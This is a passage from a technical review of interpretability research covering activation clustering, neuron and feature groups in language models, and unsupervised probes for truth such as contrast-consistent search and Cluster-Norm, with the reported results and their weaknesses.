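The clustering was repeated on five open models with real instructions for translation, grammar and factual knowledge. In LLaMA-7B, it separated the three categories with an F1 of 0.959. This result is harder to interpret because the paper reports only the best layer for each model, and because French words, English verbs and country names may be easy to tell apart even without an instruction.

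### Why attention could pull tokens together

A separate line of theory predicts that the tokens of a single text will cluster as they pass through the layers. *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as interacting particles. It proves that if every layer uses the same weights, tokens tend to cluster around limiting positions that depend on the starting tokens as the number of layers goes to infinity.

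*Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) studies a version in which tokens are points on a sphere. In its simplest form, token i moves towards the weighted average

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

where a larger β concentrates attention on similar tokens. If β is 5, a token 20 degrees away has 0.74 times the weight that token i has in its own average. A token 120 degrees away has about 1/1,800. Nearby tokens therefore merge quickly, while distant groups hardly attract each other.

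*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) proves that tokens eventually collapse into one cluster when each can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. In simulations, however, the tokens seldom collapse this way and instead form several clusters that last for a very long time.

Real models violate the assumptions in several ways, and later work suggests that the differences matter. *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (Fedorov, Sander and colleagues, 2026) shows that the randomness of untrained weights can prevent the collapse to one cluster. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) finds that attention that changes over time can leave tokens stuck at intermediate positions. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) presents a theory in which training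 lets tokens leave the clustered state near the final layers.

*Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In early and middle layers, nearly all of a token's nearest neighbours are other occurrences of the same word. In the final layers, that share falls to around 0.2 to 0.4 for text with a varied vocabulary. The parallel is loose, because occurrences of the same word start from the same vector and so form a cluster before any attention is applied.

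### Stable regions of the residual stream

Activations might also form groups that the later layers treat alike. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* by moving gradually from one activation to another. They took activations A and B from the last token of two prompts, after the first layer, and replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, they measured how far the final activation moved from its original position.

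Between prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", the output barely changed at first, jumped partway along, then levelled off. Between two prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. The researchers interpret the flat stretches as stable regions and the jump as the boundary between them.

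The test was repeated on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights showed an almost straight line. Training therefore creates the boundaries, at least in the OLMo and Qwen2 models tested. Gemma was an exception.

Activations can fall near a boundary even when the output changes sharply there. A model that answered "hot" above 20 degrees and "cold" below would have two stable regions even if the temperatures in its inputs varied continuously.

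Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, come closer to testing where real activations lie. They moved along a circle through two activations and measured how quickly the output of later layers changed. Between activations from natural text, the rate of change usually rose to a peak, or barrier. They found no such barrier between synthetic activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with AUROCs of 0.938 to 0.996. Natural activations therefore have structure that their mean and covariance don't capture. But the pairs came from random places in random documents, so many of the barriers may just separate different words.

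Finlayson and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the neurons, which the theory of token clustering leaves out. They also used the barriers for steering, choosing a strength for each activation that would move it into the target region. Compared with a fixed strength, this method reduced non-Chinese tokens by 19% and increased Chinese tokens by 4% when steering from English to Chinese.

### Are the clusters discrete or imposed?

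K-means returns clusters even when the data is continuous. If points are spread evenly along a line, k-means with k = 2 cuts the line in half, and the average silhouette is about 0.63, not far below the usual threshold for strong clusters. Exemplar Partitioning has the same limitation. On a line of length 10 with a threshold of 1, it would produce between 5 and 10 regions, depending on the order of the points. Rumbelow obtained 203 or 20,295 regions from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B just by changing the threshold.

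Researchers can choose the number of clusters in advance, as a hypothesis about how many groups exist. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) clusters sentences from models' reasoning with a deliberately small SAE, whose dictionary size is set to the expected number of reasoning mechanisms.

Interpretable clusters don't prove that activations fall into separate groups. If someone cut a rainbow into six bands, people could name most of them, although the colours change smoothly. The 97% score in the Qwen2.5-7B study has the same weakness, because a judge could also recognise what 20 neighbouring points in a continuous space have in common. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that activations in the models it studies lie near a smooth, gently curved surface with about 15 to 22 dimensions, but also show clusters in two-dimensional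 plots.

A proper test for gaps would compare the clusters with those found in gapless data of similar shape, or look for activations between the clusters. None of the clustering studies above does either. Only Rumbelow measures stability across seeds. Wu and Varshney come closest to testing an untrained model, since they follow their model from the start of training. The Qwen2.5-7B study lists seed stability and an untrained model as future checks. The untrained model matters especially for that study, because some of its clusters consist of a single word, and random layers could probably keep many words apart.

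Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, looked for gaps between clusters in a case where earlier work had suggested a continuous structure. The activations for the seven days of the week lie roughly in a circle, in calendar order. If the circle were continuous, a point between Monday and Tuesday might represent late Monday, or uncertainty between the two days. They collected 49,678 excerpts of natural text that ended in a weekday and studied mostly Llama-3.1-8B. The activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them. Adding a time of day moved an activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

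This is good evidence of gaps between seven separate words, but those words already have different vectors before the first layer. Refusal and truthfulness don't correspond to single words, so they may vary more gradually.

The gaps also affect steering. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) argues that models assign meaning to points between the vectors for known words. But when Gupta and colleagues steered around the weekday circle at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days, while at layer 28 it changed more smoothly. Doubling a steering vector's strength at an early layer may therefore barely affect the answer in one region and change it completely in another.

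## Groups of neurons and features that work together

Researchers who group neurons or SAE features, rather than activations, can switch off or amplify a whole group and see how the output changes. Choosing a control is difficult because a group of neurons that each strongly affect the output will change it even if the neurons are unrelated.

### Neuron communities in Llama-3.1-8B

The six neurons behind "an" came out of an automatic search for what Shilov and colleagues call neuron communities. They ran ten million prompts, mostly from web pages, encyclopedia articles and mathematical text, through Llama-3.1-8B. At the last token of each prompt, they scored every neuron by

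score = |h × ∂log p/∂h|

where h is the neuron's value, p is the probability of the model's most likely next token, and the derivative measures how fast log p changes as h changes. The score estimates how much log p would change if h dropped to zero. A neuron with a value of 2 and a derivative of 0.3 scores 0.6. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

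They then linked pairs of neurons that were among the top scorers on the same prompts unusually often. Suppose two neurons are each among the top scorers on 100,000 of the ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. The team linked them only if the actual count was at least eight standard deviations above the expected one, or about 1,250 prompts in this example. They also required every linked pair to appear together on at least five prompts. The Leiden algorithm then divided the network of links into groups. Its resolution setting controls how small the groups are, so the team ran it at six settings and pooled the results. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which rank near the top on more than a fifth of all prompts, and kept groups of at most 128 neurons.

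The team tested the groups on another ten million prompts. In each test, they set some neurons to zero in chosen layers and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, using KL divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same. If the model originally gave the next token a probability of 100%, a KL divergence of 0.2 means that probability fell to 82%, and 0.7 means it fell to 50%.

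| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | the group | at least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | all except the "always on" neurons | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except the group and the "always on" neurons | at most 0.2 |

Without the layer test, sufficiency would show little. If a prediction doesn't depend on the neurons in those layers, removing nearly all of them doesn't change it, so any group that is kept looks sufficient.

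The community containing the six neurons passed on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". The team also sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the group passed on them. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons gave values mostly near zero. Keeping only the six neurons and four "always on" neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave a median of 0.053.

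The neurons in this group can compensate for one another's removal. With only the group and the "always on" neurons active in those layers, removing any single member left the average KL divergence at 0.06 to 0.07. Removing two particular members raised it to 0.65, and removing a third raised it to 2.20. A researcher who tested these neurons one at a time could easily have concluded that none of them mattered. Other groups depend heavily on one neuron. In a group that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

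### Prompts with and without a passing group

At least one group passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. A group that passes in one layer explains only part of a prediction, because the other layers still run normally. The share fell to 8.7% when a single group had to pass across at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. The single-layer share was 6.7% when groups had at most 16 neurons.

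Random neurons are a weak control because most neurons do little on any given prompt. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues used a better control by shuffling neurons between groups within each layer. This kept each group's size and layers but changed which neurons were together. The shuffled groups passed on 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real groups. The combinations therefore matter, but the shuffled groups still passed nearly a third as often, probably because one strong neuron, like the one in the copying group, can be enough for a group to pass whatever its partners are.

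The other 89.7% of prompts don't necessarily depend on large, diffuse sets of neurons. The search could have missed small groups in several ways:

- It looks only at the last token, so it can't find neurons that read the numbers earlier in "2+5=".
- At each resolution setting, it assigns a neuron to only one group, even if the neuron has several roles.
- The scores can miss relevant neurons. Earlier research had tied 28 neurons in one layer to addition, and the 40 top-scoring neurons in that layer on addition prompts included only 17 of them.
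- Rare behaviours may appear on too few of the prompts to produce links.

The tests can also rule out a prompt regardless of how its neurons are organised. If attention heads determine the next token, or other layers compensate for the missing neurons, the prompt fails the layer test. The 10.3% is best read as a lower bound for these tests and this mix of text. Trying more resolution settings would barely raise it, since 14 settings gave 10.4%.

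Most of the groups have narrow functions. The team used a language model to label 5,281 of them, so some labels may be wrong. About 42% of these complete common phrases such as "each other", and another 20% suppress a particular word that the model being studied would otherwise overuse. Grammar accounts for only 3% of the labelled groups but 15% of the prompts they cover. None of the eight categories resembles truthfulness or refusal. The prompts contained few conversations in which a model might refuse, so the search had little chance of finding a refusal group.

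### Dallas, Texas, Austin

To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could first get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for neurons that carry out each step in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

They scored neurons by their contribution to the five most likely next tokens. Their method also uses derivatives, but treats the model's nonlinear operations as linear around the given prompt, which made the scores more accurate in their tests. It found 257 high-scoring neurons. The team read descriptions of these neurons that a language model had written for an earlier project, and picked 23 neurons with descriptions that seemed especially meaningful. They sorted the 23 into six groups, matching categories that other researchers had found in a different model.

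| Group | Neurons | Layers | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | the word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | words ending in "un" |

To steer a group, the researchers multiplied its neurons' values by a number α between −4 and 4. An α of 1 changes nothing, 0 switches the group off, and negative numbers reverse the sign of its values. Steering changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. This is consistent with the model first identifying the state and then looking up its capital.

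The evidence for the six groups comes from one question, with a value of α selected for each group. The main experiment also lacks a control, such as 23 of the other 234 high-scoring neurons divided at random into groups of the same sizes, with α chosen in the same way. If those groups also changed the top prediction, a change alone would be little evidence that the labels are correct. The switch to another state's capital would still be informative, because random damage would be less likely to produce such a specific mistake.

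The result for "state" is harder to interpret. The six neurons may contribute little to the answer, or other neurons may compensate when those six change, as members of the "an" group do for one another.

In a further experiment on 50 questions of the same kind, the team varied a single neuron from the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value. For most of the questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas. This is stronger evidence than the single Dallas question, but it does not show how much the rest of the group contributes.

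### SAE features that activate together

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped SAE features in Gemma 2 2B using only a handful of prompts. For each prompt, they kept the five strongest features at every token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if the correlation between their values across the prompt's tokens exceeded 0.9. After dropping features active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected set as a component.

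Two features that are both active only on the word "China" will correlate almost perfectly in a prompt of a few dozen tokens. Activating together therefore isn't evidence that one influences the other or that the two work together, so that evidence has to come from the interventions.

The researchers identified components for concepts, such as China, and for relations, such as "capital of". They steered the model by setting the features of one component to zero and raising those of another to a fraction of their maximum value. The model normally answers "Beijing" when asked for the capital of China. Replacing the China component with the Nigeria component changed the answer to "Abuja", and replacing the "capital of" component with the language component changed it to "Chinese". Making both replacements changed it to "English".

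The team measured how often the model gave the predicted new answer in three tasks, which covered facts about 10 countries, translations of 11 words into three languages, and five ways of transforming 8 verbs.

| What the steering replaced | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

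Steering worked best for changing the language of a translation, with an average success rate of 98%. Steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked when only the relation changed. Part of the failure may be because synonyms and antonyms depend on context, but the past tense of a verb is usually fixed. Steering also failed for some concepts. When the team steered towards "sink" in past-tense prompts, the model wrote "sought" and "slid", so the component may represent words beginning with "s".

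Deng and colleagues chose the best steering strengths using the same prompts on which they reported success. This hardly affects the 98%, because every strength they tried from 0.25 to 0.40 gave the same result. It matters more for changing the word in a translation, where success fell from 75% at a strength of 0.05 to 51% at 0.10 and 18% at 0.15.

As a control, the study steered with only the most influential feature of each component. On country facts, this succeeded 83% of the time for both concepts and relations, and 75% when steering the two together. The full components did 10 to 15 percentage points better, so the grouping helps, but one feature accounts for most of the success. The study didn't steer with random groups of the same size. It compared components from the same prompt by switching each one off, and typically only two or three had a large effect.

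The team also checked for side effects. Switching off the country components left the model's accuracy at 93% or higher on all three tasks, excluding questions about the country and fact concerned. Switching off the verb components reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73%, even though many of the questions had nothing to do with verbs. The verb components were the most damaging to remove and also the hardest to steer with.

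The results for country facts carried over to the larger Gemma 2 9B, with success rates of 92% to 97%. They carried over less well to features from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input. Steering with translation components built from these features worked only about 27% of the time.

### Clustering possible continuations

A model may reach similar answers in different ways. To look for such cases, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) clustered the continuations a model might write after a prompt in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*. They collected 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. For each answer, they used a separate model to compute a vector representing its meaning. They also computed a list of attributions, which estimate how much each transcoder feature in the prompt raised or lowered the scores of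 the answer's tokens.

K-means clusters that were tight by one description could be poor by the other, so the researchers combined both in a single quantity to minimise:

L = H + β[γDₘ + (1 − γ)Dₐ]

Dₘ and Dₐ measure how far answers lie from their cluster centres in meaning and in attribution, and γ sets the balance between the two. H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which rises as the answers spread over more clusters. Splitting a cluster into equal halves raises H by ln 2 (about 0.69) times the cluster's share of all the answers, weighted by probability. If the cluster holds half the total weight, the split is worthwhile only if it reduces the β term by more than about 0.35. A larger β produces more clusters, but the researcher doesn't choose their number directly.

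For a question about who sang a song, the method's coarsest setting produced three clusters that differed in style. For example, one contained band names with extra detail, and another used minimal formatting. The singers named varied widely within each cluster. As with the answer letters in the Llama 2 experiments, the most prominent grouping followed the form of the answer rather than its content.

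To steer towards a cluster, Cho and colleagues took its most central answer and selected the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions. They scaled these features to between zero and double their normal values and measured how the token scores of the cluster's answers changed. If the features matter to the whole cluster, stronger steering should raise these scores.

The correlation between steering strength and the change in score was 0.20 to 0.39, depending on the settings. Features from a random answer in the same cluster gave correlations of 0.10 to 0.23. Features from the central answers of clusters based only on meaning gave −0.13 to 0.05, and doubling them lowered the scores they were supposed to raise. Clusters that use attribution thus provide better steering targets than clusters based only on meaning. The main comparison doesn't include steering with clusters based only on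 attribution, so it can't show whether meaning adds anything.

The effects are also modest. Switching off the features lowered the cluster's total score by an average of 0.9 to 2.2, while amplifying them as far as the method allowed raised it by only 0.3 to 0.6. The experiment measured token scores, and a higher score doesn't necessarily change the answer the model writes. These results are much weaker evidence of control than the changed answers in the country experiments.

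### Networks borrowed from brain imaging, and k-means on neurons

In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) used independent component analysis, which brain researchers apply to scanner data to find regions that are active together. They extracted ten template networks using 100 texts from each of four datasets, then looked for similar networks in other texts. They counted two networks as similar if the shared neurons made up more than 20% of the distinct neurons in the two networks. For example, two networks of 100 neurons each would need to share at least 34.

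In GPT-2, nearly all the templates recurred across news, encyclopedia, mathematics and code, and one recurred 208 times in a single kind of text. In ChatGLM3-6B, half of them never recurred, and none recurred more than eight times in any kind of text. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten networks may be too few to capture them. The result could also mean that the method finds stable groups only in small models. The team reports that masking certain networks, typically with less than 2% of the neurons, significantly impairs performance. The neuron community study likewise found that small groups can matter a great deal.

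However, the "neurons" in this study are the entries of each layer's output, which combines the contributions of the layer's actual neurons. Arora and colleagues compared output entries with actual neurons on subject-verb agreement, such as "the parents are". With their initial scoring method, they needed about 100 times as many output entries as neurons to preserve the model's behaviour. Output entries are therefore a poor starting point for finding small groups.

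K-means can also group neurons, but the groups depend on the input data. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, average a model's final activations over examples of a concept, such as hate speech, and feed the average back into GPT-2 large to get one number per neuron. K-means clusters these numbers, and the method switches off the cluster whose neurons have the largest average effect on words related to the concept. With one number per neuron, k-means divides the range of values into intervals, so it groups neurons that have similar values for the concept, whether or not they work together on any actual prompt. The neuron community study links neurons that repeatedly appear together across many prompts, which is better evidence that they share a role.

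### Hand-picked and automatic groups

Researchers who pick groups by hand can look for ones that correspond to a step in an explanation, such as "Texas" in the Dallas question. The automatic search in Llama-3.1-8B would probably have missed some of the "Texas" neurons, because any that act at the word "Dallas" do so before the last token.

However, the choice can influence the result. The Dallas groups depend on written descriptions, which can be wrong. Deng and colleagues examined descriptions of SAE features and found that those for components from prompts about Spain never mentioned Spain, and that some components for "beautiful" included features about Scotland. They concluded that searching the descriptions for keywords would not reliably find the right components.

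Their own solution has a different weakness, because the algorithm finds the components automatically but the researchers chose which ones to use. For country facts, they switched components off and selected those that changed the answers most systematically. They then tested steering with differently worded questions about the same countries. This does test generalisation to new wording, but the success rates may overstate how well steering would work on countries that played no part in the selection. A stricter test would choose the "capital of" component using some countries and steer with it on others. The researchers propose selecting components automatically, based on which influential ones recur across prompts, but leave this to future work.

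Automatic selection doesn't always produce small or easily described groups. In their subject-verb experiments, Arora and colleagues took the highest-scoring neurons from 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new pairs. When they kept about 200 neurons and replaced all other neurons' values with their averages, the model's behaviour was almost perfectly preserved. This is a more demanding test than the Dallas experiment, but 200 neurons without individual roles explain less than a group labelled "Texas".

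The neuron community study has the strongest controls because it applies the same thresholds to thousands of groups, tests them on new prompts and compares them with shuffled groups. It mostly explains set phrases, word choice and formatting. Studies of hand-picked groups currently explain more interesting behaviours, such as combining two facts, but offer much weaker evidence that the grouping itself is responsible.

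## Training probes from clusters

A researcher without reliable labels can try to build a probe from clusters instead. This would be useful for questions that people answer wrongly or cannot answer at all, because a probe trained on their labels could learn their mistakes. But the clusters must separate the activations by the property the probe is meant to detect, and an algorithm that uses only the activations will separate them by whichever difference is largest.

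Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of true and false statements on each of two topics. The topic means are 20 units apart, and the means for true and false statements are 6 units apart in a perpendicular direction. Splitting by topic moves each centroid 10 units closer to its points, which removes 10² = 100 units of squared error per point. Splitting by truth removes only 3² = 9. K-means therefore splits by topic, and the resulting classifier is right about truth half the time. The top principal component also follows topic, for the same reason. A probe trained on truth labels would still be about 99.9% accurate, given the same noise as in the earlier example of class means 6 units apart.

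### Pairing a statement with its negation

K-means would separate true texts from false ones if the researcher first removed the effect of topic. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed doing this with contrast pairs. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and made two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". The texts differ only in the answer, so one is true and the other false.

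The researcher records the activation at the last token of each text, then subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. This removes the average effect of the word itself. Many studies also divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting one activation in each pair from the other cancels the topic. Ideally, the difference points one way when the correct answer is yes and the opposite way when it is no.

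There are three common ways to split the pairs into two groups. K-means looks for two clusters among the differences. The second method computes the top principal component of the differences and splits them by sign. The third, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe that converts each activation into a probability p of being true. For each pair, it minimises

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

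where x⁺ is the "Yes" activation and x⁻ the "No" activation. The first term, for consistency, is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second, for confidence, is small when at least one of them is near 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent but give 0.25.

None of these methods can identify which group is the true one. Researchers usually choose the assignment that is more than 50% accurate, which requires a few labels. As *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out, CCS also needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

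### Arbitrary features satisfy the objective

Burns and colleagues hoped that few properties other than truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the question can satisfy the condition.

Let h be 1 if the question contains the letter z and 0 otherwise. A probe could output p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. These probabilities are 1 and 0 for a question with a z, and 0 and 1 for a question without one. Both terms of the objective are zero in either case, so the probe gets the best possible score even though it only detects the letter z.

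A second theorem shows that for any CCS probe and any other way of dividing the questions in two, there is a probe that produces that division and has the same score. Wherever the original probe disagrees with that division, the new probe replaces both of the original's probabilities with 1 minus their value. The consistency term doesn't change, because (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² equals (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)². The confidence term doesn't change either if it rewards probabilities near 1 as much as those near 0, as in the corrected version that the researchers used.

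These proofs show that the objective allows such properties, but not that a linear probe can represent every one or that training will find it. A linear probe can't satisfy the objective just by detecting the letter z, because both texts in a pair contain it and would get the same probability. The probe needs a direction along which the property has opposite effects in the "Yes" and "No" texts.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) explains how such a direction can arise. Suppose half the prompts contain one distracting word and half contain another. Along some direction, changing "No" to "Yes" moves the activation by 13 units with the first word and by 7 with the second. Normalisation removes the average shift of 10, leaving a difference of +3 for the first word and −3 for the second, a pattern that CCS can't distinguish from truth.

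### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether such distractions matter in practice, mostly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They used k-means, PCA and CCS to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and all three methods did well with ordinary prompts. The team then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, for all three methods.

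K-means and PCA now sorted the prompts by their last word. CCS's results varied with its random starting point, and many of its 50 runs identified the word with 100% accuracy. Logistic regression trained on the correct labels still worked, but the researchers report its accuracy on the training data, which is weak evidence when the activations have so many dimensions. A PCA plot of the activations provides better evidence, since it shows the reviews still separated by sentiment, though less prominently than by the added word.

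The second experiment used a more realistic distraction. Each prompt described Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. The researchers caution that the probes may not represent Alice's opinion and could instead just detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

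In a third experiment, earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, but she stated no opinion about the new text. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer she would give for new texts about companies, while k-means and PCA stayed accurate.

On a topic-classification dataset, however, the correct answer was more prominent than "Banana" or "Shed" in Chinchilla's activations, and k-means and PCA found it. The random words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL. These exceptions fit the worked example, since an unsupervised method can find the intended property when that property causes the largest remaining difference. But without labels, the researcher can't easily tell whether it does.

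### Which part of CCS does the work?

In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. This suggests that the consistency condition contributes little. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) tested this directly in Llama 2 7B by training probes with one term of the objective at a time.

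On statements about which country a city is in, the full objective reached 99% accuracy, the confidence term alone 98%, and the consistency term alone only 70%. The confidence term pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, which is easiest along directions where the activations vary a lot. It therefore helps when truth causes much of that variation, but leads the probe to the wrong feature when something else does.

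CCS still does more than find the direction with the most variance, because the consistency of a difference within pairs can matter as well as its size. When Schouten and Bloem used activations from the full stop after each city statement, the top principal component of the differences was 51% accurate and the second was 97% accurate. CCS reached 98% to 99% from every random start.

One proposed method looks for directions along which the activations of the two members of a pair nearly cancel, relative to how much activations vary along that direction. This problem has an exact solution that needs no random starting point and ranks all the directions by how well they meet the criterion. If several directions score about equally well, the dataset probably contains more than one property that changes within pairs.

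In COPA, a dataset in which the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect, the top direction tracked whether the chosen event was pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly above the best CCS run at 68%. A researcher can therefore use the ranking to spot a bad dataset, but needs labels or a close look at examples to identify the right direction.

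### Cluster-Norm

Laurito and colleagues responded to the distraction problem with a method that clusters the data before training the probe. It has four steps:

1. Average the two activations in each pair. This should cancel truth, because every pair has one true and one false text.
2. Cluster the averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance.
3. Normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster.
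4. Train CCS or compute the top principal component as usual.

In the example with shifts of 13 and 7, clustering would separate the two distracting words. Subtracting each cluster's average shift then removes the distraction entirely, so truth can become the largest remaining difference.

The team repeated the distractor experiments with Mistral-7B and tested the probes on held-out examples. They used ordinary normalisation on these examples, so the probes had to work without information about which clusters the examples belonged to. The table gives average accuracies, with the figure for Cluster-Norm after the arrow.

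| Experiment | CCS | Top principal component | Logistic regression with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 → 0.77 | 0.51 → 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 → 0.77 | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.85 |
| True or false claims, plain prompt | 0.66 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.81 |
| The same claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.79 → 0.79 | 0.81 |

Cluster-Norm recovers much of the accuracy lost to random words, with similar improvements in five other models. It is still much less accurate than a probe trained with labels.

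The improvement from 0.56 to 0.77 for Alice may not come from removing her opinion. Most of the ordinary CCS probes for Mistral-7B did no better than chance on the reviews, but few of them predicted her opinion, so something else must have caused many of their errors. Probes predicted her opinion more often in some of the other models, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. The team also couldn't reproduce the experiment with Alice's dislike of capitalism, because ordinary CCS was already highly accurate in all three models they tried.

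The last two rows show a problem that Cluster-Norm doesn't address. The "Professor Smith" prompt describes a careful expert who avoids common myths, and it raises accuracy with or without clustering. A probe may therefore find what a character in the prompt would believe, and the method doesn't distinguish this from what the model has learned about the world.

The method also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about truth. A model might work out the correct answer before it reaches "Yes" or "No", and both activations could then contain that answer. Clustering could put all the questions whose answer is yes in one cluster. Every "Yes" text in that cluster would be true, so subtracting the average "Yes" activation would remove the information about truth that the researcher wants.

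### Harder tests of unlabelled probes

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions. Llama 3.1 8B had to identify correct solutions to school mathematics problems, some of which had an irrelevant feature added at random. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy when the added feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense.

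The researchers also used political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's predictions still matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exception was a combination of many probes based on principal components, but combining probes didn't reliably solve the other problems.

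They tried Cluster-Norm on only some of the datasets and concluded that it didn't meaningfully change their findings. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) also subtracts cluster means from activations, but does so to measure angles between features, so it doesn't test whether Cluster-Norm helps a probe find truth.

Unbalanced training data can also cause problems. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every text that calls a solution correct is false, so normalisation should remove the information about truth. But Canavan and colleagues found that CCS and PCA did about as well or better with this data than with balanced data. They did significantly worse when every solution was correct. Normalisation should cause failure in both cases, so it can't fully explain these results.

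When 99% or 100% of the computer command sequences used for training were safe, no method trained on them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 in distinguishing safe sequences from malicious ones. A probe trained with labels on a much easier task, deciding which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 on the command sequences in Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Labels from an unrelated task can be more useful than clusters from the target task if the probe transfers well.

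### Labelled probes on new datasets

Labels keep a probe from learning topic instead of truth when the two are unrelated in the training data. The probe can still learn a feature that accompanies truth only in that dataset, like the answer letters in the earlier refusal example, so it also needs testing on other datasets.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) measured how well probes transfer between two parts of HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), in *Aggregate and conquer*. They learned directions in Llama 3.1 8B from the question-answering part and applied them to the part covering more general hallucinations. Some probes used the best single layer, and others combined all layers. One used a Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), a nonlinear classifier that also finds the directions that most affect its predictions.

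| Probe | Accuracy, question answering | Accuracy, general | F1, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one layer | 92.8% | 71.0% | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5% | 81.8% | 0.638 |
| Linear regression, one layer | 92.0% | 78.6% | 0.617 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9% | 84.0% | 0.711 |
| RFM with linear regression, all layers | 93.7% | 84.6% | 0.721 |
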